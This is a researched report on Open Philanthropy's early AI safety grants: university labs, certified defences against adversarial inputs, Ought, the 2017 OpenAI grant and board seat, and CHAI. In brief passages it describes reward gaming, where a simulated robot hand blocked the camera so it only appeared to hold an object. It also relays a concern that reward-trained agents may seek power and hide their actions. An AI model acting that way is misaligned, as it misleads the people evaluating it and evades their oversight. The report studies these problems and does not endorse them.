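Dewey said that the problems Open Philanthropy thought most important were a little unusual and hard to communicate, so he wanted to talk with professors and students until they found projects that suited both sides. He called the results "relationship-based grants". Under an open call, researchers would have had to commit to a plan before anyone had discussed the subject with them. Open Philanthropy also had some complaints about FLI's 2015 call.

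This approach takes a lot of staff time and favours people whom the staff can easily meet. About two-thirds of the university money went to Stanford and Berkeley, both a short drive from Open Philanthropy's office in San Francisco. One of the recipients, Steinhardt, had already reviewed MIRI's papers as a technical advisor. Few people in 2017 knew both machine learning and AI safety, so some overlap between advisors and recipients was hard to avoid, but with an open call, Open Philanthropy would at least have learned who else wanted the money.

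Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) gives three goals for the grant and others like it: to build a "pipeline" for younger researchers, to make progress on technical problems, and to establish AI safety as a field of research. The Levine and Dragan grant had essentially the same goals. Liang's grant would support about three graduate students and roughly 20% of his own research time. Open Philanthropy said it would decide whether to renew it based on his results, his next plans and how well the programme had brought students into the field. It thought the most likely reason to stop would be Liang finding that alignment research didn't suit him or his students.

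Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising, but it left his agenda open and planned to talk with him in detail about every six months and informally about once a month. He had already persuaded Dewey of the value of one line of research that Dewey had doubted. Liang thought he could make progress that experiments would confirm, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to matter for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy accepted that the second claim would be much harder to check.

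#### The Montreal grant

The largest lab grant was also the least specific. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), which it considered one of the top academic labs in deep learning. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal received $1.6 million of it, and Pineau and Precup, at McGill University, received $800,000. Bengio had presented several possible projects, but he was free to replace them all with better ones, as long as the new projects were about AI safety.

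Open Philanthropy (2017) was interested in MILA mainly because it understood that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time with Bengio before moving to other universities or to companies. It also thought MILA was already fairly well funded, so it asked the professors how much more they could use productively on safety. Bengio said $400,000 a year and the McGill professors said $200,000, and Open Philanthropy gave them those amounts.

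Some technical advisors had reservations about Bengio's plans too. Open Philanthropy was "not especially concerned", since it expected researchers in a new field to disagree. Doubts about the research had counted heavily against MIRI in 2016, but those doubts were more serious, and the professors, unlike MIRI, had a supply of machine learning students. Open Philanthropy would probably not renew Bengio's grant in 2020 if he spent half or more of the money on directions that it did not find promising.

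### Certified defences

Liang's lab soon produced work on adversarial inputs. Researchers would publish a defence against them that resisted every known attack, and someone would then invent an attack that beat it. One group had recently broken seven defences from a single 2018 conference. Liang, Steinhardt and Aditi Raghunathan wanted a proof, which they called a certificate, that no attack within a fixed limit could succeed, including attacks nobody had thought of yet.

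For the simple classifier above, a certificate is easy to produce. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.1 cannot move the total by more than 3.92, so any image of a 3 with a total above 3.92 is safe. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, and finding the exact worst case for a single image could take hours even in a small network. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) instead calculated an upper limit on the damage by bounding how fast the network's scores could change across all the images the attacker could produce. The actual damage never exceeds this limit, though it may be smaller.

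They trained a small network to read handwritten digits while keeping this limit low. It misread 4.2% of ordinary test images. They proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%, and a strong attack that they ran raised it to about 16%. But the method gave almost no useful guarantee for networks that other people had trained in other ways.

The three fixed much of this in a second paper, which acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy as well as FLI. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, began with the basic unit of these networks. It takes a number x and outputs z, which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This rule has a kink in it, which makes the worst case hard to calculate, but three conditions express it exactly:

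- z(z − x) = 0, so z is either 0 or x.
- z ≥ x.
- z ≥ 0, so z has to be the larger of the two.

Multiplying out the first condition leaves only the products z² and zx. The researchers treated each product as a new unknown and required the full table of products to be "positive semidefinite", a condition that any table built from real values satisfies. Some impossible tables also satisfy it, so the calculated maximum may again be too high. But the problem becomes a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve.

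Earlier methods based on linear programming bounded each unit separately, which can make the overall bound too loose. In one of the paper's examples, two inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. One unit receives a + b and the other receives a − b. Each unit can output 2, but only with opposite values of b, so the true maximum of their total output is 2. The linear method gives a bound of 3, while the semidefinite method, which tracks the inputs the units share, gives about 2.4.

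The paper also proves that, for a network with random weights, n inputs and one layer of n hidden units, the linear bound grows in proportion to n², while the semidefinite bound almost certainly grows no faster than n^1.5. The semidefinite bound's advantage therefore increases with the size of the network.

The experiments used 1,000 images of digits. On the network from the first paper, the guaranteed maximum error fell from 35% to 20%. On a four-layer network that the researchers had trained to resist attacks, but not to be easy to certify, the linear method could not certify any images. The new method guaranteed at most 18% error, and an actual attack caused 9% error, so the true figure was between the two. Each image took around 25 minutes of computing. The work includes both theorems and experiments, but it counts as empirical research because the researchers trained and tested learning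 systems.

This is quite close to the useful, checkable progress that Open Philanthropy's advisors had found lacking in MIRI's work. But the guarantees covered only small changes to images, and Raghunathan and her colleagues noted that many successful attacks make plainly visible changes. Other researchers were working on the same problem. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong released a certificate based on linear programming shortly after the first version of the Stanford group's, and Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake certified several digit-reading networks by exact search at about the same time as the second paper. Soares had argued that the machine learning community would do work like this anyway, and he seems to have been largely right about this problem. The stronger case for the grant is probably that it gave students a reason to work on safety.

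#### Security research at Stanford

The $100,000 for Boneh and Tramèr also funded work on adversarial inputs. Open Philanthropy justified the grant by describing Tramèr as a very strong doctoral student already doing excellent work on machine learning security, a subject it expected to be very important for AI safety. It also called the gift "a small nudge" to move the field in a good direction.

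Open Philanthropy did not tie the gift to a particular project, but a paper the two wrote soon afterwards shows the kind of research they did. A defence usually protects against one type of change, such as a slight change to every pixel. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether a network could resist several types at once. They first proved that it can't in one simple setting, where the data has one strong clue to the right answer and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue survives small changes everywhere, but fails if the attacker makes one large change to that clue. A classifier that adds up the weak clues has the opposite problem. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier in this setting can do better than guessing.

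They then trained real networks against several attacks together. This usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each attack alone. The worst case was a digit-reading network trained against three types of change, which got only about half of the attacked images right. Training had made its weaknesses hard to find with the kind of attack the researchers were using. A follow-up by other researchers, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), adds that Tramèr and Boneh did not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so the true results for some of their networks could be even worse.

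### Robots at Berkeley

Levine and Dragan wanted to find out whether the failures that AI safety researchers had predicted would appear in real machines. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) says they would each spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students.

Levine and Dragan's proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, argues for experiments over pure theory. It suggests that the number of ways to misread a simple instruction grows exponentially as the surroundings become more complex. If so, many failures will never show up in a toy problem, and researchers need robots in reasonably complicated places to see them.

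The two professors planned to design some tasks in which a robot could score well by doing the wrong thing. For example, a robot might have to deliver a container of liquid when the task is easier if it empties the container first. A robot that had learned only to get the container to its destination might pour out the liquid and still score perfectly. Other failures could come from the robot's own experience. In one of Levine's earlier experiments, a robot learned early on how to pick up rubber erasers, and afterwards overwhelmingly preferred them to other objects. The professors also wanted to study how ordinary people try to correct a robot, and to test possible remedies, such as having the robot estimate its own uncertainty or infer its goal from human behaviour.

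They expected their methods to remain useful even if their findings became outdated. Future systems might be very different from the robots of 2017, but researchers would still need to know how to run a good safety experiment. MIRI expected nearly the opposite, that a theory of ideal reasoning would apply to whatever systems people eventually built.

A later paper from the same professors, which the grant may or may not have funded, illustrates reward learning in practice. A system that learns what people want by trial and error may have to do something dangerous to find out that they dislike it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that simulates behaviour instead of carrying it out. The system first learned a model of how its surroundings worked, then used it to generate the sequences of actions whose ratings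 would teach it the most. A user rated them, and a neural network learned to predict the ratings. In a simple navigation task and a car racing game, this worked significantly better than earlier methods when the system had to start from unfamiliar positions. However, the users were simulated, so the experiment avoided much of the difficulty of learning from real people, who can be inconsistent or misunderstand what they are rating.

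### Ought

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford, founded Ought to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Open Philanthropy gave it general support grants of $525,000 in May 2018 and $1 million in November 2019.

Ought mainly studied factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into parts that different people can answer separately. Suppose someone wants to know whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion, but nobody has time to read the whole report. One person breaks the question into parts, such as whether a particular table supports a particular claim. Each part goes to someone who sees only that part and may divide it again. The first person then uses the replies to answer the original question. Ought ran experiments with people to learn how well this works.

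This research matters for AI safety because people may one day need to judge answers that are too complicated for any one person to check. If they can split the checking into small enough steps, AI systems could learn to do those steps, and people could repeat the process on harder questions while still understanding why an answer is right. "Amplification" refers to this gradual extension of human judgement. The approach works only if most hard questions can be divided without losing something that only a person who sees the whole would notice.

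Open Philanthropy thought that this research was important and neglected, and that Stuhlmüller would change course if something went wrong. It also relied heavily on Christiano, who was enthusiastic about Ought, had helped to develop the ideas behind it and was giving it money himself. His donation suggests that he was sincere but makes him a less independent judge. Open Philanthropy admitted that the outside evidence was thin, citing "minor indications" that Ought was well run, such as a place in a Stanford start-up programme. It neither expected many academic publications nor counted on them.

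Ought is the hardest of these grantees to classify. In 2018 it planned to begin with conceptual research and prototypes, and to become more empirical over time. This report counts both of its grants as empirical because the experiments with people were the more distinctive part of its work. Giving more weight to the early plan could move the first grant, of $525,000, to theory, which would leave about $8.6 million for empirical research.

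### Renewals and later work

Open Philanthropy continued to fund most of these groups. Liang received another $1.5 million over three years, in a grant dated November 2021 by Longterm Wiki, an online database. Open Philanthropy said it hoped the grant would speed up technical progress and create a pipeline for younger researchers. It no longer listed its third goal from 2017, establishing the field, perhaps because the field was already established. The Montreal institute, now called Mila, received $2 million over two years, or $1 million a year, up from $600,000 a year before. Dragan's lab at Berkeley later received $775,000, and Steinhardt's received a further $100,000 for its operations.

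The students' later careers are some evidence that the pipeline worked. Raghunathan later held an Open Philanthropy fellowship, which *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) acknowledges. Steinhardt was still at Stanford when he worked on the certificates, and by December 2019 he was a professor with a grant for his own students. But he had been advising Open Philanthropy since at least 2016, so his interest in the subject didn't come from Liang's grant.

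Support for Ought also grew. It received $1,593,333 in 2020, though according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set that amount, as it had for MIRI. Longterm Wiki now lists Ought's grants under Elicit, an AI research tool that Ought developed.

Later grants to Stanford moved towards measuring language models. Liang's group received $250,000 for an engineer to work on Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a project that runs many different tests of what such models can do and how safe and fair they are. Open Philanthropy also became more willing to use open calls. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* describes an $880,000 grant, made through a public request for proposals, to test how well language models come up with ideas for machine learning research. Testing language models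 is much easier to explain in a public notice than AI alignment was to explain to machine learning professors in 2017.

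## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, more than three times what the university labs and Ought together received from 2016 to 2019. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, a little over a year old, and most of its work aimed to make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted a role in how OpenAI handled safety and governance, and expected that role to matter more than the research the grant would fund.

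### The terms

Open Philanthropy (2017) committed $10 million a year for three years in general support. Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (as long as there was promising work to do), detailed analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups already working on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

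OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the broader partnership. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked with its leaders, other AI labs and safety organisations, and their own technical advisors.

Karnofsky's influence as a director depended partly on the size of the board. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax returns, lists five directors for 2017: Karnofsky, Elon Musk, Sam Altman (a co-founder who later became chief executive), Greg Brockman (another co-founder) and the chief operating officer. The 2018 return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists eight voting members and reports that Karnofsky spent three hours a week on the role.

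### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a partnership

Open Philanthropy thought that a small number of organisations outside universities and government would be essential to reducing the risks from AI. It looked for ones that were explicitly trying to develop transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisors, it decided that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, best fitted this description. A third company, Vicarious, published too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to be sure whether it fitted too.

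Open Philanthropy expected leading AI labs to matter for safety in several ways. They could give safety researchers somewhere to work, which would become more important if industry overtook academia. If a leading lab took AI risk seriously, other researchers would be more likely to see it as a legitimate subject. And if transformative AI seemed close, these labs would help shape the discussion of what governments and others should do.

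Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It hoped that working closely with OpenAI would lead to more safety work there and elsewhere. It also expected to understand AI research better and get to know top researchers, both of which would help with its other grants. OpenAI was an attractive partner because its leaders seemed to share Open Philanthropy's values but start from different assumptions. Both organisations were in San Francisco, and some of their staff already knew each other.

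Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had differed mostly in their assumptions about openness. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, but that labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 it had seen newer statements from OpenAI that allowed for such secrecy, and it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

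Emails released later, many through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, suggest that the gap had been small for some time. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a January 2016 email in which OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have read OpenAI's leaders correctly. But the email also shows that OpenAI's public emphasis on openness did not fully reflect its plans, which should worry a funder that had to decide how far to trust its leaders.

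#### The size of the grant

Open Philanthropy expected the amount to surprise people. It said that explaining its full thinking would be prohibitively difficult, but it gave some reasons. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought AI safety would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in this case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead. A close relationship with an important lab would let it respond to many situations, while a particular line of research might prepare it for only one.

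The remaining reason was practical. Open Philanthropy disliked providing too much of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI had other large donors.

These reasons support a large grant, but they don't explain why it was $30 million rather than $10 million or $60 million. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it described the larger grant it had considered and its reasons for rejecting that option. It published no such comparison for the OpenAI grant, which was 60 times as large.

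### What the money paid for

The tax returns give a rough picture of OpenAI's finances. These are the nonprofit's figures, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 |

If the first $10 million arrived in 2017, it covered about 35% of OpenAI's spending that year. It was more than the roughly $7.9 million OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2017. The full $30 million equals roughly a quarter of the contributions OpenAI received from 2017 to 2019.

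The payment dates are uncertain. ProPublica's *SCHEDULE O*, an attachment to the 2018 return, mentions a $20 million donation pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. That amount matches what would have remained of the grant after one instalment, but the attachment doesn't name the donor, and Open Philanthropy had announced only $10 million a year.

OpenAI's returns don't separate safety from other research or give the size of its safety team. In 2018 the nonprofit had 113 employees and listed two technical accomplishments. It had trained a human-like robot hand to manipulate objects with unusual dexterity, and trained a system that beat a team of very strong players at the video game Dota 2. It also mentioned programmes for new researchers, testimony to Congress by two of its leaders, and a charter setting out its principles. Safety was a small part of the technical work, though its exact share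 isn't public.

OpenAI's staff mainly trained learning systems, so under the main rule the grant counts as empirical research. But describing all $30 million as empirical research on safety would be misleading. If a tenth of the money reached safety researchers, that would be $3 million, less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave the university labs.

Sorting by purpose instead puts the grant closest to strategy, because Open Philanthropy wanted to influence a lab that might become very powerful. Its hopes for safety careers and the field's standing, however, seem more like institution-building. The grant would be easier to classify if it had simply funded safety research, as OpenAI first asked. Because it makes up a quarter of the money in the record and its category depends on the sorting rule, any total for empirical research also needs to be given without OpenAI.

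The last year of the grant is even harder to classify. OpenAI says that in March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a company inside the nonprofit. OpenAI LP was a "capped-profit" company, which can take money from investors but limits their returns. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and several leading researchers now received much of their pay from a related organisation. The final $10 million may have paid for research only indirectly, or later.

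### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI produced one important safety result in the first year of the grant. In June 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system using people's judgements of its behaviour. The method is a form of reward learning, which Dewey had made a priority.

The method works in a loop:

1. The system acts, and a person watches two short video clips of what it did and chooses the better one.
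2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts the person's choices.
3. The system practises getting high scores from the reward model, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

The person compares two clips without having to score them. If the reward model gives one clip a score of *a* and the other a score of *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. If the person chooses the clip with the lower score, training raises that score and lowers the other one.

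In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a formula that rewards a good backflip would have been much harder. An obvious weakness of the method is that the system learns to do what looks good to the person. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

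Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant doesn't connect the money to this project. The researchers published about three months after the announcement, so they had probably done much of the work before the grant could have affected it. Several of them worked at DeepMind, which the grant didn't fund. At most, the project is an example of the kind of research Karnofsky was supposed to encourage.

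It also shows that safety research can be hard to separate from capabilities research. Developers later used the same basic method, under the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", to turn language models into useful assistants such as ChatGPT. Someone who thinks OpenAI's products have made the world less safe could count this as a harm of its safety research.

### Criticisms of the grant

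#### The price of the seat

Some people thought $30 million was cheap for a board seat, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had reportedly pledged. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) disagreed. He argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have been getting something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. People deciding where to give or work would see that a respected funder of AI safety had put more into OpenAI than into all its other AI safety grants combined, and would conclude that OpenAI was good for safety.

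One commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed Open Philanthropy's approval. Hoffman answered that he worried less about people who already knew the subject than about those who would come to it a year later. Another objection was that OpenAI's $1 billion had only been pledged, so $30 million might be a much larger share of the money it could spend.

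The tax returns support this last objection, showing that the nonprofit received about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2021, far less than $1 billion. This makes Hoffman's argument from the low price much weaker. But he also argued that if the money did matter, it was helping to expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk from AI.

The emails show that Altman had a role in mind for Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, almost two years before the grant. In June 2015, before the lab existed, he proposed a five-person governing group that included Moskovitz, and Musk agreed. Altman may have wanted the sort of prestige that Hoffman described, or he may just have wanted rich people who cared about the subject.

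#### Faster progress in AI

The charge that the grant sped up AI capabilities is more serious, because it would count against the grant even if Karnofsky was an excellent director. General support let OpenAI do more of what it was already doing, which was mostly capabilities research. Its leaders also thought they were in a race. In February 2016, Musk told Brockman that they had to hire the best people in the world or DeepMind would beat them. That September, Altman sent Musk proposed terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, as much as one year of the later grant. When Open Philanthropy explained its decision, it did not discuss the risk that the grant would speed up capabilities.

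Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps by asking existing donors for more or by creating its for-profit company sooner. This argument has some merit, since Musk had promised in 2015 to cover whatever other donors did not. But he actually gave about $38 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial of his lawsuit, and he left the board in February 2018. Without the grant, OpenAI might have had to approach investors earlier, with less to show them, which could have slowed it down or made it more commercial without slowing it down.

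Some people on both sides think the money mattered less than the people the grant may have brought to OpenAI. If it made OpenAI look like a good place for those worried about AI risk, talented people may have joined and then worked on capabilities as well as safety. That would be a version of Hoffman's endorsement problem, though it's very hard to tell how many of them would have joined anyway.

Karnofsky responded to the general criticism in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, while he was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called it highly debatable that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He also distinguished OpenAI's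 overall effect from that of the grant, much of which was about taking part in early decisions. That distinction is fair, but it means the case for the grant depends on what he did with his board seat.

#### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. They married in August 2017, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*.

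The ties are a problem mainly because they affect the argument for the grant, which depended on OpenAI being one of the two leading labs of its kind. Open Philanthropy said it based this judgement largely on the views of its technical advisors, at least two of whom were OpenAI employees. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, would also take the seat on OpenAI's board.

In its defence, Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties at the time and consulted people at other labs and safety organisations. Few people knew both machine learning and AI safety, as was also evident from its university grants. Pieter Abbeel, one of the Berkeley grantees, had been on OpenAI's technical staff in 2016 and 2017. By 2019 Christopher Olah was there too, so three of the four advisors who had judged MIRI's research in 2016 had worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was also right that OpenAI would become one of the most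 important AI developers, which suggests that the advisors were well informed, whatever their interests.

The ties later became financial. Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI and acquired equity there, and she and her brother then helped to found Anthropic, one of its main competitors. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Karnofsky wrote that he believed almost everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the equity he was exposed to, but that he didn't expect everyone to find this reassuring. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. These interests can't explain a decision he made in 2017, but they are a reason for caution about anything he has said since on whether OpenAI has been good for the world.

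### What became of the partnership

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years. It wanted to know whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's actions or Open Philanthropy's views, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and how much the two organizations agreed on the risks from advanced AI.

OpenAI's importance is the easiest of these to judge. By the time of the 2026 trial, it was valued at $852 billion. It had finished converting to a for-profit structure the previous October, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. The nonprofit that received Open Philanthropy's money had $14.7 million in total assets at the end of 2024. Two years later it was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's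 *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing *The New York Times*. Open Philanthropy has no share in any of this because its grant was a donation, not an investment.

The two organisations' agreement about risk is more doubtful, and much of the evidence dates from after Karnofsky left the board in 2021. He cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. She was by then at the Georgetown policy centre that had received Open Philanthropy's other very large AI grant. Open Philanthropy's published terms gave it no right to choose Karnofsky's successor, but the board still had a member with similar concerns.

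In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, she said in video testimony at the 2026 trial that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not being informed about things. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

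This testimony calls for some caution because it comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers used the former insiders' accounts to attack Altman's credibility. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was also about Musk's dealings with OpenAI, not Open Philanthropy's. Even so, Toner's account counts against the idea behind the grant, because a director can't do much about the safety of a product if she first hears of it on social media.

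In September 2026 Christiano, one of the two housemates in the 2017 disclosure, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk that rapidly improving AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within the next three years. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was concerned partly because developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. But he was encouraged that the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking the problem seriously.

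There is much less evidence about whether Karnofsky's seat changed anything. Defenders of the grant have said that he encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that this led to some good changes, but that legal restrictions prevent them from giving details. He was a director when OpenAI created its capped-profit company, which could be a sign of his influence or of its limits. The grant does not seem to have continued at its old level, since the nonprofit received only $2.7 million from all donors in 2020. Open Philanthropy may have decided against a renewal, or OpenAI may no longer have needed donations once it could raise money from investors. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but Karnofsky's four years on the board are hard to judge that way because the people who credit him with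 changes have not described them.

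## A new academic centre: the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, seven months before the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which studies how people can keep control of AI systems at least as capable as they are. Its leader was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used AI textbooks.

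Seven other professors joined as co-investigators or collaborators. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. Abbeel and Dragan later shared in the separate grants to Berkeley labs.

Open Philanthropy made four more grants, all smaller, by the end of 2019. Three went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that works with the centre.

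| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launching the centre |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff for CHAI, BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers, other support for CHAI |
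| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |

The five grants total $7,114,440, about 6% of the $117 million and slightly more than MIRI received. All five count here as institution-building because they paid to found the centre or help run it. The $250,000 for engineers is borderline because engineers in a machine learning group mostly work on experiments, but reclassifying it would move only about 0.2% of the $117 million.

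### What the centre needed

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The launch grant provided $1.1 million a year, more than half of the first-year estimate but less than a sixth of the later one.

Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy understood that most of this was already committed or soon would be. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and a decision was many months away, so Open Philanthropy set the size of its grant without waiting.

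Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to offer the centre much money soon, and it understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. If it was right on both points, the grant decided whether CHAI would open in 2016. Open Philanthropy could not claim as much for its grant to OpenAI, which had other large donors.

### Why a centre

Open Philanthropy funded the centre mainly to help researchers work on AI safety. It expected the centre to make it much easier for researchers curious about safety to learn about the subject, talk to people working on it and perhaps build a career in it. Researchers already working on safety might be able to spend more time on it and do better work. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety as a normal part of AI and machine learning. MIRI had little contact with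 mainstream academia, so it could do little to raise the subject's standing there.

Russell was a large part of the center's appeal to Open Philanthropy, which thought he was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. He also communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field.

Open Philanthropy also drew on its study of how earlier philanthropists had built new academic fields. Its impression was that successful efforts very commonly included paying for new centres. This is weak evidence by itself, because unsuccessful efforts may have founded centres just as often, and a subject that is already growing for other reasons will tend to acquire them. Open Philanthropy described the study as still in progress, so it may not have had unsuccessful efforts to compare with the successful ones.

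Before giving MIRI $500,000 in the same year, Open Philanthropy commissioned eight outside reviews of MIRI's papers. Its account of the Berkeley grant, which was 11 times as large, describes several conversations with Russell but no comparable review of his research. A review mattered less if the main aim was to bring people into the field. The size of the grant is therefore poor evidence of how highly Open Philanthropy rated CHAI's research plans.

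### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

BERI hires people to do work that CHAI needs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, BERI had helped the centre with web development and events by July 2017, and might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators. Open Philanthropy's impression was that academic institutions often have trouble spending money flexibly on such support.

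Suppose a doctoral student needs an experienced programmer for three months to get an experiment running. The university may have to create a post, advertise it and fit it into a pay scale. By then, the student has probably written the code alone, and less well than the programmer would have. An outside nonprofit can hire the programmer on contract. The 2017 grant also paid for BERI's core staff, partly because Open Philanthropy thought BERI might eventually help other academic groups in the same way.

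BERI soon began to support CHAI's research more directly. Professors and students told Open Philanthropy that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support, which led to a $250,000 grant. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* dates the grant to January 2019. The $705,000 that Open Philanthropy gave later that year included a year's support for machine learning researchers BERI had hired. After 2019, Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $1,126,160 for a computer cluster for CHAI and a part-time administrator to help manage it.

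By the end of 2019, the BERI grants totalled about $1.36 million, nearly a quarter of the launch grant. Open Philanthropy had wanted a university centre for its standing and its students, but was now funding a second organisation to avoid the drawbacks of working through a university. The $200,000 supplement of November 2019 went directly to Berkeley. Open Philanthropy expected it to support research by students and postdocs, whom a university is well set up to employ.

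### Whether the forecast came true

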